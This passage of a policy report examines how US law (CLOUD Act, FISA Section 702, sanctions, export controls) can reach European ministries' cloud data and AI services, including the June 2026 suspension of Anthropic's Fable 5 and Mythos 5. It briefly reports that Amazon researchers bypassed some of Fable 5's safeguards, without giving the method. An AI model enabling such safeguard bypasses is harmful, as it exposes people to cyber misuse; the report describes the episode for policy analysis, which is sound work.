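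A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a large spending bill. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it, and the Court dropped the case because nothing remained to decide.

The Act added a rule about location to an older law on stored communications. A provider under American jurisdiction must disclose the communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it keeps them inside or outside the United States. Any one of the three is enough. A company that rents machines in another company's data centre may not possess the disks, but it controls the files if it can retrieve them. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, also concludes that control is enough even when the data is in Switzerland.

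Prosecutors need a warrant to get the contents of messages or files. As Richard (2025) explained to the French Senate in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a judge must find reasonable grounds to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. The Act does not require American prosecutors to show that the crime is serious, although Corine de Bilbao, Microsoft France's president, told the Assemblée nationale that it must be, as with terrorism. Prosecutors can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval.

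The Act gives a provider 14 days to contest an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies by signing an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have agreements in force, but the EU does not. A provider holding a German ministry's data would therefore have to rely on comity. Under this older doctrine, the judge weighs the two countries' interests, the importance of the data, the penalties the provider faces abroad and whether prosecutors could get the data another way, but can still enforce the order.

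According to Chavez, Justice Department guidance from 2017 favours requesting data from the organisation that uses a cloud before going to its provider. That would give a ministry the chance to object. But the department can change its guidance, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer about an order.

### Section 702 after the lapse

Under Section 702, a special court approves the whole programme for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The agencies then choose foreigners abroad as targets, without a court order for each one, and direct American providers to help collect their communications. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies need not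 suspect a target of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information about foreign affairs, so they could target an official negotiating a trade agreement.

A CLOUD Act warrant normally covers what the provider has stored when the warrant arrives, while a Section 702 directive can require help with collection for months ahead. Section 702's reach over machines in Europe is less clear. Richard says it covers servers outside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service describes it as domestic surveillance of people abroad. The text of Section 702 has no rule on location like the CLOUD Act's.

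In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the range was now "dizzying". The change matters to a host state because a company that maintains equipment may now face a directive even if it does not offer email or storage.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing authorisations remain in force until their own end dates. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved the latest one in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says that providers must still comply with directives. They can challenge a directive in the same court, which can hold them in contempt if they lose and still refuse. In 2008 the court held that directives under an earlier surveillance law still bound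 providers after that law had expired. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that people on all sides expected new challenges to fail.

As of 18 November, negotiators had not agreed whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes senior Democrats pushing for renewal before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes it unless it includes major reforms. The main reform under discussion, a warrant requirement for searching the collected data for Americans' communications, would not help a European ministry.

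Even a permanent lapse would not completely protect a ministry. The US government would then generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A ministry would meet that condition because FISA counts a foreign government as a foreign power. US agencies can also tap networks abroad under Executive Order 12333 without any provider's help.

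### A provider caught between two laws

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Data may still be transferred on the GDPR's other grounds, but these are narrow. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, does not accept a foreign court's decision as a sufficient legal basis by itself, according to CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act*. Article 48 covers only personal data, but the EU's Data Act has a similar rule for other data in the cloud.

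France also has a 1968 "blocking statute" that prohibits giving foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty or essential interests. It also bars sending such information abroad as evidence except through a treaty. A company that receives a foreign request must tell the French government.

Suppose a New York judge orders an American provider to disclose a French benefits ministry's case files. The provider can ask prosecutors to approach the ministry, or to send a treaty request to the French authorities, who could lawfully order disclosure. It can also ask the judge to narrow or cancel the order because it conflicts with French law. If the judge refuses, the provider has to break either US or French law.

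The provider would probably obey the American court. The US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about the French blocking statute, that such laws do not stop American courts from ordering a company to produce evidence. The statute's maximum fine for a company is only €90,000. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but a regulator has to discover the disclosure first, and the provider may be under an order to keep it secret. An American judge knows at once if the provider has disobeyed and can fine it every day until it complies.

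According to eucrim's *CCBE Assesses U.S. CLOUD Act*, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe wants a new legal-assistance treaty with the United States that refers explicitly to the CLOUD Act. It also wants an independent European authority to receive notice before a company sends any data. Of the two proposals, prior notice would help a ministry more, because it would end the secrecy of these disclosures.

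### Whether a trustee breaks the chain

American courts disagree on what "control" means. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. A trustee therefore has to deny the supplier both the legal right and the practical ability to obtain the data.

Germany's interior ministry commissioned a legal opinion from the University of Cologne on US authorities' access to cloud data. According to datenrecht.ch, the opinion dates from March 2025 and became public in redacted form that December, after a freedom-of-information request. The heise online article *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports the opinion's conclusion that this access is far-reaching even for data stored in the EU. How far it extends depends on who owns and runs the service.

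**A US company's subsidiary in Europe** gives the least protection. If Microsoft's American staff can administer a server in Frankfurt, the files on it are in the same position as the Dublin emails. Local staff and a German address make little difference if the parent can retrieve the files or tell the subsidiary to.

The data protection law firm SMP dissents, arguing that using an American group's EU subsidiary is not in itself a transfer of data to the United States, because American access is purely hypothetical. A court in Karlsruhe took a similar line in 2022, when it let a public buyer rely on a bidder's promise to keep data in Germany. These arguments concern whether a customer breaks European law by signing the contract, and they do not show that an American warrant would fail.

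**A US-owned European cloud with separate governance** is harder to judge. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with European managers and staff, infrastructure in Germany and a separate company to manage security keys. Amazon's representatives told the Assemblée nationale that German and European law would apply first. But Amazon still owns the business, and the owner of an ordinary German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions, although they need not obey one that breaks the law. An American judge could fine Amazon until its German managers complied or Amazon proved that it had no means of making them comply. The separation gives Amazon a much better argument than it would have with an ordinary subsidiary, but no court has tested that argument in a published ruling.

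A European operator that licenses US software, such as S3NS, Bleu or Delos, comes closest to putting data beyond the reach of US disclosure law. The US supplier neither holds the data nor has a right to demand it. Google owns 5 per cent of S3NS, its representative testified, but a small shareholder cannot order a company to disclose its customers' data. De Bilbao said under oath that Microsoft could not supply data held in a SecNumCloud-qualified cloud.

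The supplier may still receive data by accident. When a program crashes, it can save a copy of the machine's memory, which might include a claimant's letter. If the operator sends that file to the supplier for diagnosis, the supplier possesses the letter. The operator should remove customer data from such files or keep the files in the country.

US law is less clear on whether the government could make a supplier put a secret channel into an update. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a locked iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could demand such work. Because this is unsettled, the operator would have to rely on its own checks of each update.

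**A European firm with US business** can come under American jurisdiction. The CLOUD Act's disclosure duty applies to providers with enough contact with the United States for a court there to have power over them, even if they are not American-owned. Whether a firm has enough contact depends on the facts of each case. A German company that sells cloud services directly to Americans is more exposed than one whose separate American subsidiary has no access to the group's European systems. *Data sovereignty with cloud software* reports that BITMi, an association of medium-sized German IT firms, read the Cologne opinion as proof that companies based, managed and owned in Europe are the safest choice. They probably are, but BITMi's members sell such services, and European ownership alone does not remove the risk.

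| Structure | Example | Likely reach of a US order |
|---|---|---|
| US subsidiary in Europe | Microsoft's ordinary European data centres | Yes, for any data the group can read |
| US-owned cloud with separate governance | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Uncertain; depends on the owner's power over the managers and on technical access |
| European operator licensing US software | S3NS, Bleu, Delos | Not through the supplier, unless it receives data through support or updates |
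| European firm with US business | SAP's own cloud | Possible, if a US court has jurisdiction over the company that controls the data |

One company can fit two of these descriptions. Delos licenses Microsoft's software, but its owner, SAP, does a lot of business in the United States. Prosecutors who failed to get data from Microsoft could try SAP, and a court would then have to decide whether SAP controls the data that Delos holds. Prosecutors would have much less basis for a demand on a state-owned operator without American business, such as the Bundeswehr's BWI.

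Other states claim similar powers. In 2024 a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud, a French company, to produce account data connected with servers in France, Britain and Australia. French officials warned the company that answering directly would violate the blocking statute. An Ontario judge still upheld the order in September 2025 because OVHcloud did business in Canada. The company asked a higher court to review the decision. Richard also lists Chinese and Indian laws that require companies to help the state. The EU's e-evidence regulation similarly lets an authority in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever the provider keeps it.

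### What the providers said under oath

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

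Carniaux later left Microsoft. At the National Assembly hearing of 13 May 2026, the chairman, Philippe Latombe, said that Microsoft had dismissed Carniaux within days of his testimony. De Bilbao replied that the departure had nothing to do with the testimony.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, then asked representatives of the three American providers whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had rejected their objections. De Bilbao pointed to encryption and to Microsoft's promise to contest every request. Amazon's Arnaud David said the question had never come up. Only Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said plainly that his company complies when a judge orders it to. Chatelain took the others' failure to answer yes or no as a yes. That seems fair, since Carniaux had already conceded the point and no large company could openly plan to defy its home courts.

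The companies were more definite about what had happened so far.

| Company | Sworn account in May 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No request had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States | How it can be exact about secret orders |
| Google | FISA figures appear only as a range, from 0 to 500 | How many customers the orders affected |
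| Microsoft | No data from European public administrations; one case involving a private company in three years | What the French staff would know about secret orders |

The transparency reports behind these answers are useful but incomplete. Chavez notes that Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 shows that it did hand over a European business customer's content. American law allows companies to publish national-security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. Companies count sealed orders in these reports but don't describe them. One Section 702 directive can cover many targets, so a reported range of 0 to 500 orders could affect a very large number of accounts.

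David said that Amazon's figure of zero included secret requests. Latombe doubted that a company could count such requests exactly, and the reporting rules support his doubt. He also argued that Congress would not be spending time renewing Section 702 if the CLOUD Act and FISA produced nothing. (Latombe has a stake, having asked the EU's courts to annul the framework for sending personal data to the United States.) His argument shows that Section 702 yields data, but not that it yields data from ministries, since much of it may come from private email accounts.

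The sworn statements are therefore decent evidence that American prosecutors rarely obtain European government data from these companies, but much weaker evidence about intelligence collection. De Lescazes acknowledged that Google's French staff knew nothing more precise than the published range, and the other witnesses may have been no better informed. Past practice is also a limited guide to a crisis, when the US government would have more reason to want a ministry's files.

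### Prompts, logs and customer-held keys

Customer-held encryption keys are the best technical defence for stored data, because the provider can hand over only encrypted files. Metadata, such as who opened a file and when, usually remains readable.

It is unclear how many customers hold their own encryption keys. Amazon encrypts all customers' data by default, but with keys that Amazon manages. Microsoft lets customers hold their own keys at no extra charge and recommends that they do. When Chatelain asked what share of customers did so, Microsoft's technology director, Philippe Limantour, did not know, and Amazon's representative could not give a figure. A ministry that has never changed the default settings should assume that its provider can decrypt its files.

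This defence is weaker for an AI model, which must work on decrypted text. While the model assesses a claim, the claimant's letter and the answer are readable in the machine's memory, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. Limantour testified that with confidential computing only the processor handles unencrypted data, though ANSSI's director doubts that the technique is reliable enough.

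Readable copies can also remain after the model has answered, because suppliers often log prompts and answers to investigate faults or misuse. If a ministry processes a million claims a year and the supplier keeps its logs for 30 days, the logs hold about 82,000 claims at any time. The CLOUD Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". That description fits a hosted model well, so a warrant could require the supplier to hand over those logs.

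A US court can override a supplier's promise to delete logs. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order did not affect business customers whose conversations OpenAI had arranged never to store. A ministry should therefore insist that the supplier store nothing. Even then, the US government could seek an order to collect new prompts as they arrive.

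Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, can leave data exposed for longer. If the ministry fine-tunes a model on 50,000 past decisions, those files must be readable during training. The new weights may also contain pieces of them, because models sometimes memorise their training text and can repeat it. A supplier that hosts the fine-tuned model would then still hold some of the claimants' data after deleting the original files, and encrypting the archive of past decisions would not protect it.

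AI agents could extend the supplier's control to files it has never stored. Suppose an agent looks up documents through a permanent login to the ministry's case system, and the supplier keeps that login on its own servers. The supplier could then open any file the agent can open. A judge who asked what the supplier could obtain in practice might conclude that it controls the whole case system. The local operator can prevent this by running the agent on its own machines, or by issuing logins that open a single case and expire within minutes.

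## Services cut off on US orders

A local operator may keep a ministry's files away from American prosecutors and still lose the American service that processes them. The US government has two main ways to stop a company from supplying foreigners. Sanctions usually target a person or an organisation, while export controls usually target a product, a destination or a use. Since 2025, officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have lost access to email, online accounts and bank cards because of sanctions. In June 2026, an export control cut off all users of Anthropic's newest models, including Americans.

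### How the two powers work

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After the president declares a national emergency, the Treasury can list a person or organisation, and American companies must then stop dealing with them. If Microsoft has promised a customer three years of email and the Treasury lists that customer in the second year, Microsoft would break the law by continuing to provide the service.

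Sometimes the threat of a cutoff is enough. In February 2026, according to Chavez, the Treasury used a related power to propose barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never had to finalise the measure, though the bank was already in trouble at home.

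The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone supplies American technology to particular countries, uses or groups of people. The department's rules cover three kinds of movement:

- an export, from the United States to another country;
- a re-export, from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, to a new user or for a new purpose within the same foreign country.

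Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". American jurisdiction over the technology continues after it leaves the country and changes hands.

The department can impose a control on one company without first publishing a rule. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

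The US government can also soften a cut-off, as it did when it licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running. But Chavez notes that such relief is discretionary and that the government can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

### The court, the judge and the refinery

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

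Microsoft's account has changed. In a statement to Danish media, the company said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection and had never stopped serving the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also denied that it had ended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Hugh Milward, another Microsoft executive, went further on 10 February 2026, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the hearing. Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. By then, Chavez writes, reports indicated that the company had warned the court to disconnect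 Khan or lose its service entirely.

If those reports are right, the earlier denials could still be literally true, because the court gave up one account to keep the rest and Microsoft never stopped serving it. Lists of services that suppliers have shut off would miss a case like this, so they probably understate how often sanctions work.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC, lost much more after the United States sanctioned him on 20 August 2025 for authorising the warrants against Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, Israel's former defence minister. Guillou told the French National Assembly's inquiry that companies had cancelled his bookings and blocked his accounts, and that he could no longer pay by card. He said his private life had become a "laboratory" of lost sovereignty. According to Theatrum Belli, Google confirmed to the inquiry that he could not use its services, even privately.

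A local operator would have helped Khan more than Guillou. If a Dutch company had run Microsoft's software for the court, Microsoft would have had no account of Khan's to close. Microsoft could still have threatened to stop supplying the operator, so the operator would have needed to be able to run the software without updates. The ICC has instead begun replacing Microsoft's software with OpenDesk, a German open-source office suite. Neither solution would have given Guillou a working bank card, because sanctions apply to every American company a person deals with.

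A supplier may also cut off services because of sanctions imposed outside its home country, as Microsoft did to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025 because Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake in it. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. EU sanctions bind companies for the business they do in the EU, and Microsoft does a great deal there. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, before the court ruled.

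The lawsuit probably helped, since Microsoft also has a large business in India. But the company had relied on a single supplier for its email and still had to find another that week. A state assessing who can compel its supplier should therefore list every government with power over a large part of the supplier's business.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

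Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the administration learned of this through Amazon's chief executive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

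At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

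Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with a list of organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

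| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of vetted organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Listed American companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | The public | Vetted organisations |

The legal basis was uncertain. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

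It was also the first time the department had treated the use of a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the older view fits the rules better, because a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The rules on deemed exports also exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can take them apart and copy them with enough work. This would weaken a government argument that using a model is an export because a competitor can ask it millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

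On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and a week later the controls were gone. Even a strong legal argument is of little use to a ministry in the first weeks, because a supplier will normally obey such an order at once and leave any legal challenge for later.

### What the government and Anthropic said

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In this account, the export control was a last resort after the company refused to fix or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a reported fear that a group linked to China might exploit the bypass, attributed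 only to anonymous sources.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. It objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

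Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5 when tested on the same tasks. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The company was testing its own defence, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything the bypass might have unlocked. The tests still weaken the government's case considerably, because Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model and a foreign attacker could already have downloaded a model with the capability the order was supposed to withhold.

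The controls ended after a negotiation. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with their testers, and computing power for their research. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly different product, and their governments had no part in setting the terms.

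### How allies reacted

The order came days before a G7 summit in France, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due at the leaders' lunch on AI. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said measures against serious risks should not discriminate against trusted partners. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said, according to Bertuzzi in *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

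The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected these reactions and similar ones from Finland and Germany.

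Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, writes that by 22 June, reports indicated that Washington would not grant Britain's request, and that Washington had made no commitment on a "trusted partner" scheme it had discussed with EU officials. The first exemptions, four days later, went to organisations in the United States.

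Some commentators found the phrase "kill switch" misleading. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues against reading the order as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. Chavez likewise describes it as a general withdrawal of a product from foreign markets. The order's breadth supports their view, since a government that wanted to punish Europe would have had little reason to let its own companies lose the models too.

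The immediate damage was also small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. An order against a model that had been in use for two years would do far more harm, and a benefits office that lost its model would have the same backlog whether or not the US government meant to hurt it.

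A government can also keep a model from allies with a request rather than an order. On 26 June another American developer, at the government's request, launched its newest models first to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. A foreign ministry outside such a group doesn't lose an existing service, but it may have to defend its networks with an older model until it gets access.

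### Claude in European data centres

European customers lost access to Fable 5 even where it ran on servers in Europe. On launch day, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products, records that access through AWS stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July. Anthropic said on 30 June that it still had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

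Hosting the model in Sweden had not put it under Swedish control. Customers had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which required them to be stored for 30 days. The regions that Classmethod found active on 1 July included Ireland, a new addition, but not Stockholm. By November, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* listed European locations only under "global" routing, which may send a request to a data centre anywhere in the world.

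Amazon's separately governed European Sovereign Cloud does not appear on that list, so it probably did not have Fable 5. S3NS was not yet offering ready-made models, and Delos was not fully open. No local operator of the kind France and Germany are building seems to have had the model in June, so the value of a trustee can only be judged by reasoning.

### A trustee that resells access

If a German trustee had bought access to Fable 5 and passed a benefits ministry's questions on to Anthropic's servers, the ministry's contract would have been with a German company under German law. But on the evening of 12 June the trustee would have been unable to provide the model, just as AWS was in Stockholm.

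The trustee could not have solved the problem by showing that its staff were reliable. Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The trustee and almost all its staff would therefore have been foreign persons. Host states often require sensitive systems to be run by their own security-cleared citizens, but an order against foreign nationals bars those citizens from doing so.

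Automating the service would not have helped either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that the controls can cover any program that sends requests to the model on a foreigner's behalf, even if that person never logs in to the model. The exemption of 26 June shows how Washington could have restored access for the trustee's staff by adding their employer to the list, but that would have been a US decision, which Washington could reverse.

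A contract could have reduced the harm a little. Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026), in *Keeping Europe’s Technological Choices Open*, suggest clauses that guarantee continued access, provide a fallback and impose real penalties when a service becomes unavailable. They accept that a customer's leverage over a supplier is less effective when a government acts on security grounds. Suppliers also commonly exclude liability for obeying the law, so a penalty would have little effect unless the ministry negotiated that exclusion away.

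The trustee would have been most useful as a single point for switching models. If 40 offices had each connected their own software to Fable 5, 40 teams would have had to find and change those connections. If all the offices' questions had gone through the trustee, its staff could have redirected them to Opus 4.8 that night, as long as they had already tested the older model on the ministry's forms. This would have worked in June because the order covered only two models. An order against Anthropic's whole range, or against all leading American models, would have required a fallback from elsewhere.

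### A trustee that holds the weights

If Anthropic had delivered a readable copy of Fable 5 to the trustee's data centre in Frankfurt on 10 June, with a permanent licence to run it, the ministry would have gone on sorting claims without interruption on 12 June, because Anthropic could not have switched the copy off.

American law would still have applied to the copy. But the copy had already left the United States, so on an ordinary reading of the rules the trustee could keep using it for the same purpose without exporting, re-exporting or transferring anything. The difficulties would begin when it had to change something. Under controls like those of June, the trustee would probably have needed an American licence to:

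- put a backup copy in Austria, which would be a re-export;
- give a newly hired Polish engineer access to the weights, which would count as a re-export to Poland;
- pass the weights to another German company or to a government agency, which would be an in-country transfer;
- receive a corrected version or technical help from Anthropic.

The rule on in-country transfers could interfere with the wartime handover to the federal authorities envisaged in the BSI's cloud criteria. If that handover included controlled American weights, they would pass to a new user, and the trustee might have to ask the US government for permission during a war.

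A trustee that held the weights would also lose its best legal argument. If it only resold the model's answers, it could say that it had received a service and that nobody had exported anything. Rozenshtein regards weights as the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and according to *Harvard Law Review*, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

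The Commerce Department could write to the trustee directly and tell it to stop. German police would not enforce the letter, but if the trustee refused, the department could put it on the Entity List, as it did with Huawei. That would make it hard for the trustee to buy American chips. The German government would then have to decide whether to protect the trustee, pay for its losses or give in. A ministry that rented access would not have that choice, because its service would already have stopped.

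This arrangement is less likely to help than it appears, for two practical reasons. If Anthropic had sealed the weights and released a key each time the model started, the order would have forbidden it to release the next key. A careful trustee would also have checked each new model for months, so it would not have installed Fable 5 within three days. It would still have been running an older model on 12 June, and the order would have made no difference to the ministry that day.

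Since June, a supplier has had another reason to refuse to send its best weights to Frankfurt. The US government might require a licence, and the supplier's customers could lose the model if the licence lapsed. The same risk applies to the code Microsoft stores in Switzerland.

### A host that runs an open-weight model

The events of 12 June would not have affected a ministry running a downloaded open-weight model, because it would have had no account to lose. Reddie points out that export controls have so far not covered open-weight models, because no government can contain them once they are public. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that the United States cannot use export controls to stop the spread of the most capable AI.

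The ministry could also make all the changes that would have caused trouble for the trustee holding Anthropic's weights. It could copy the model to Austria, hire the Polish engineer and hand everything to another agency. It could retrain the model when the law on benefits changed, without asking its developer.

Some dependence would remain, because the chips would probably still be American and the developer might keep its next model closed. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has considered blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. The ministry would still have its copy after a blacklisting, but an American cloud provider might refuse to host it. The ministry should therefore keep at least the fallback on machines that it or a domestic company owns.

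### The price of the fallback

A state that runs open-weight models to be independent of the supplier gives up some capability. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A ministry that refuses to run a Chinese model would therefore have to use one that is roughly three months further behind.

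These figures come from general benchmarks, and the true gap may be wider. CAISI, for example, put DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind than its developer did. But a ministry doesn't need the best model to sort benefit claims. If a model could do that work well enough in September, an equally capable one will still be good enough in December.

A rough calculation shows the value of a fallback. The June suspension lasted 19 days. A ministry that receives a million claims a year would receive about 52,000 in that time. If a caseworker can decide 25 claims a day, the ministry would need about 170 extra caseworkers to process them by hand over the 12 working days in that period. If it switched instead to an open-weight model that made mistakes on an additional 0.5 per cent of claims, it would make about 260 more wrong decisions. Over a full year it would make 5,000 more, which might justify hiring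 people to check the doubtful cases, but the ministry would still be far better off than with no model.

Cyber defence is a harder case than benefits. A benefits model only has to handle the claims it receives, but a model that searches the ministry's software for flaws has to find them before attackers do. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity tasks. If attackers got the best closed model in December, they could find flaws that the ministry's open-weight model would miss until the following summer. The ministry would have to make up for this with more staff, faster repairs and fewer systems exposed to the internet.

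The ministry would also need to prepare the fallback before the crisis. Another model will respond differently to the same instructions, and Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data restrictions, contracts and testing rules before they redirect work to a substitute. The ministry would need enough chips for the full load, or an agreement to take them from less urgent work. Sending 5 per cent of claims to the open-weight model throughout the year would give the ministry 50,000 results to compare with the closed model's, and staff would learn before the crisis which kinds of claim the substitute gets wrong.

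## European law on stopping and choosing foreign AI

A ministry with a tested fallback can also choose to stop a foreign model and keep working. Italy has ordered the companies behind several foreign chatbots to stop handling its residents' data, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had legal powers over the models behind such services. The EU is also negotiating a law on which cloud services public bodies may buy.

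### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban such processing. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, and did not check the age of ChatGPT's users.

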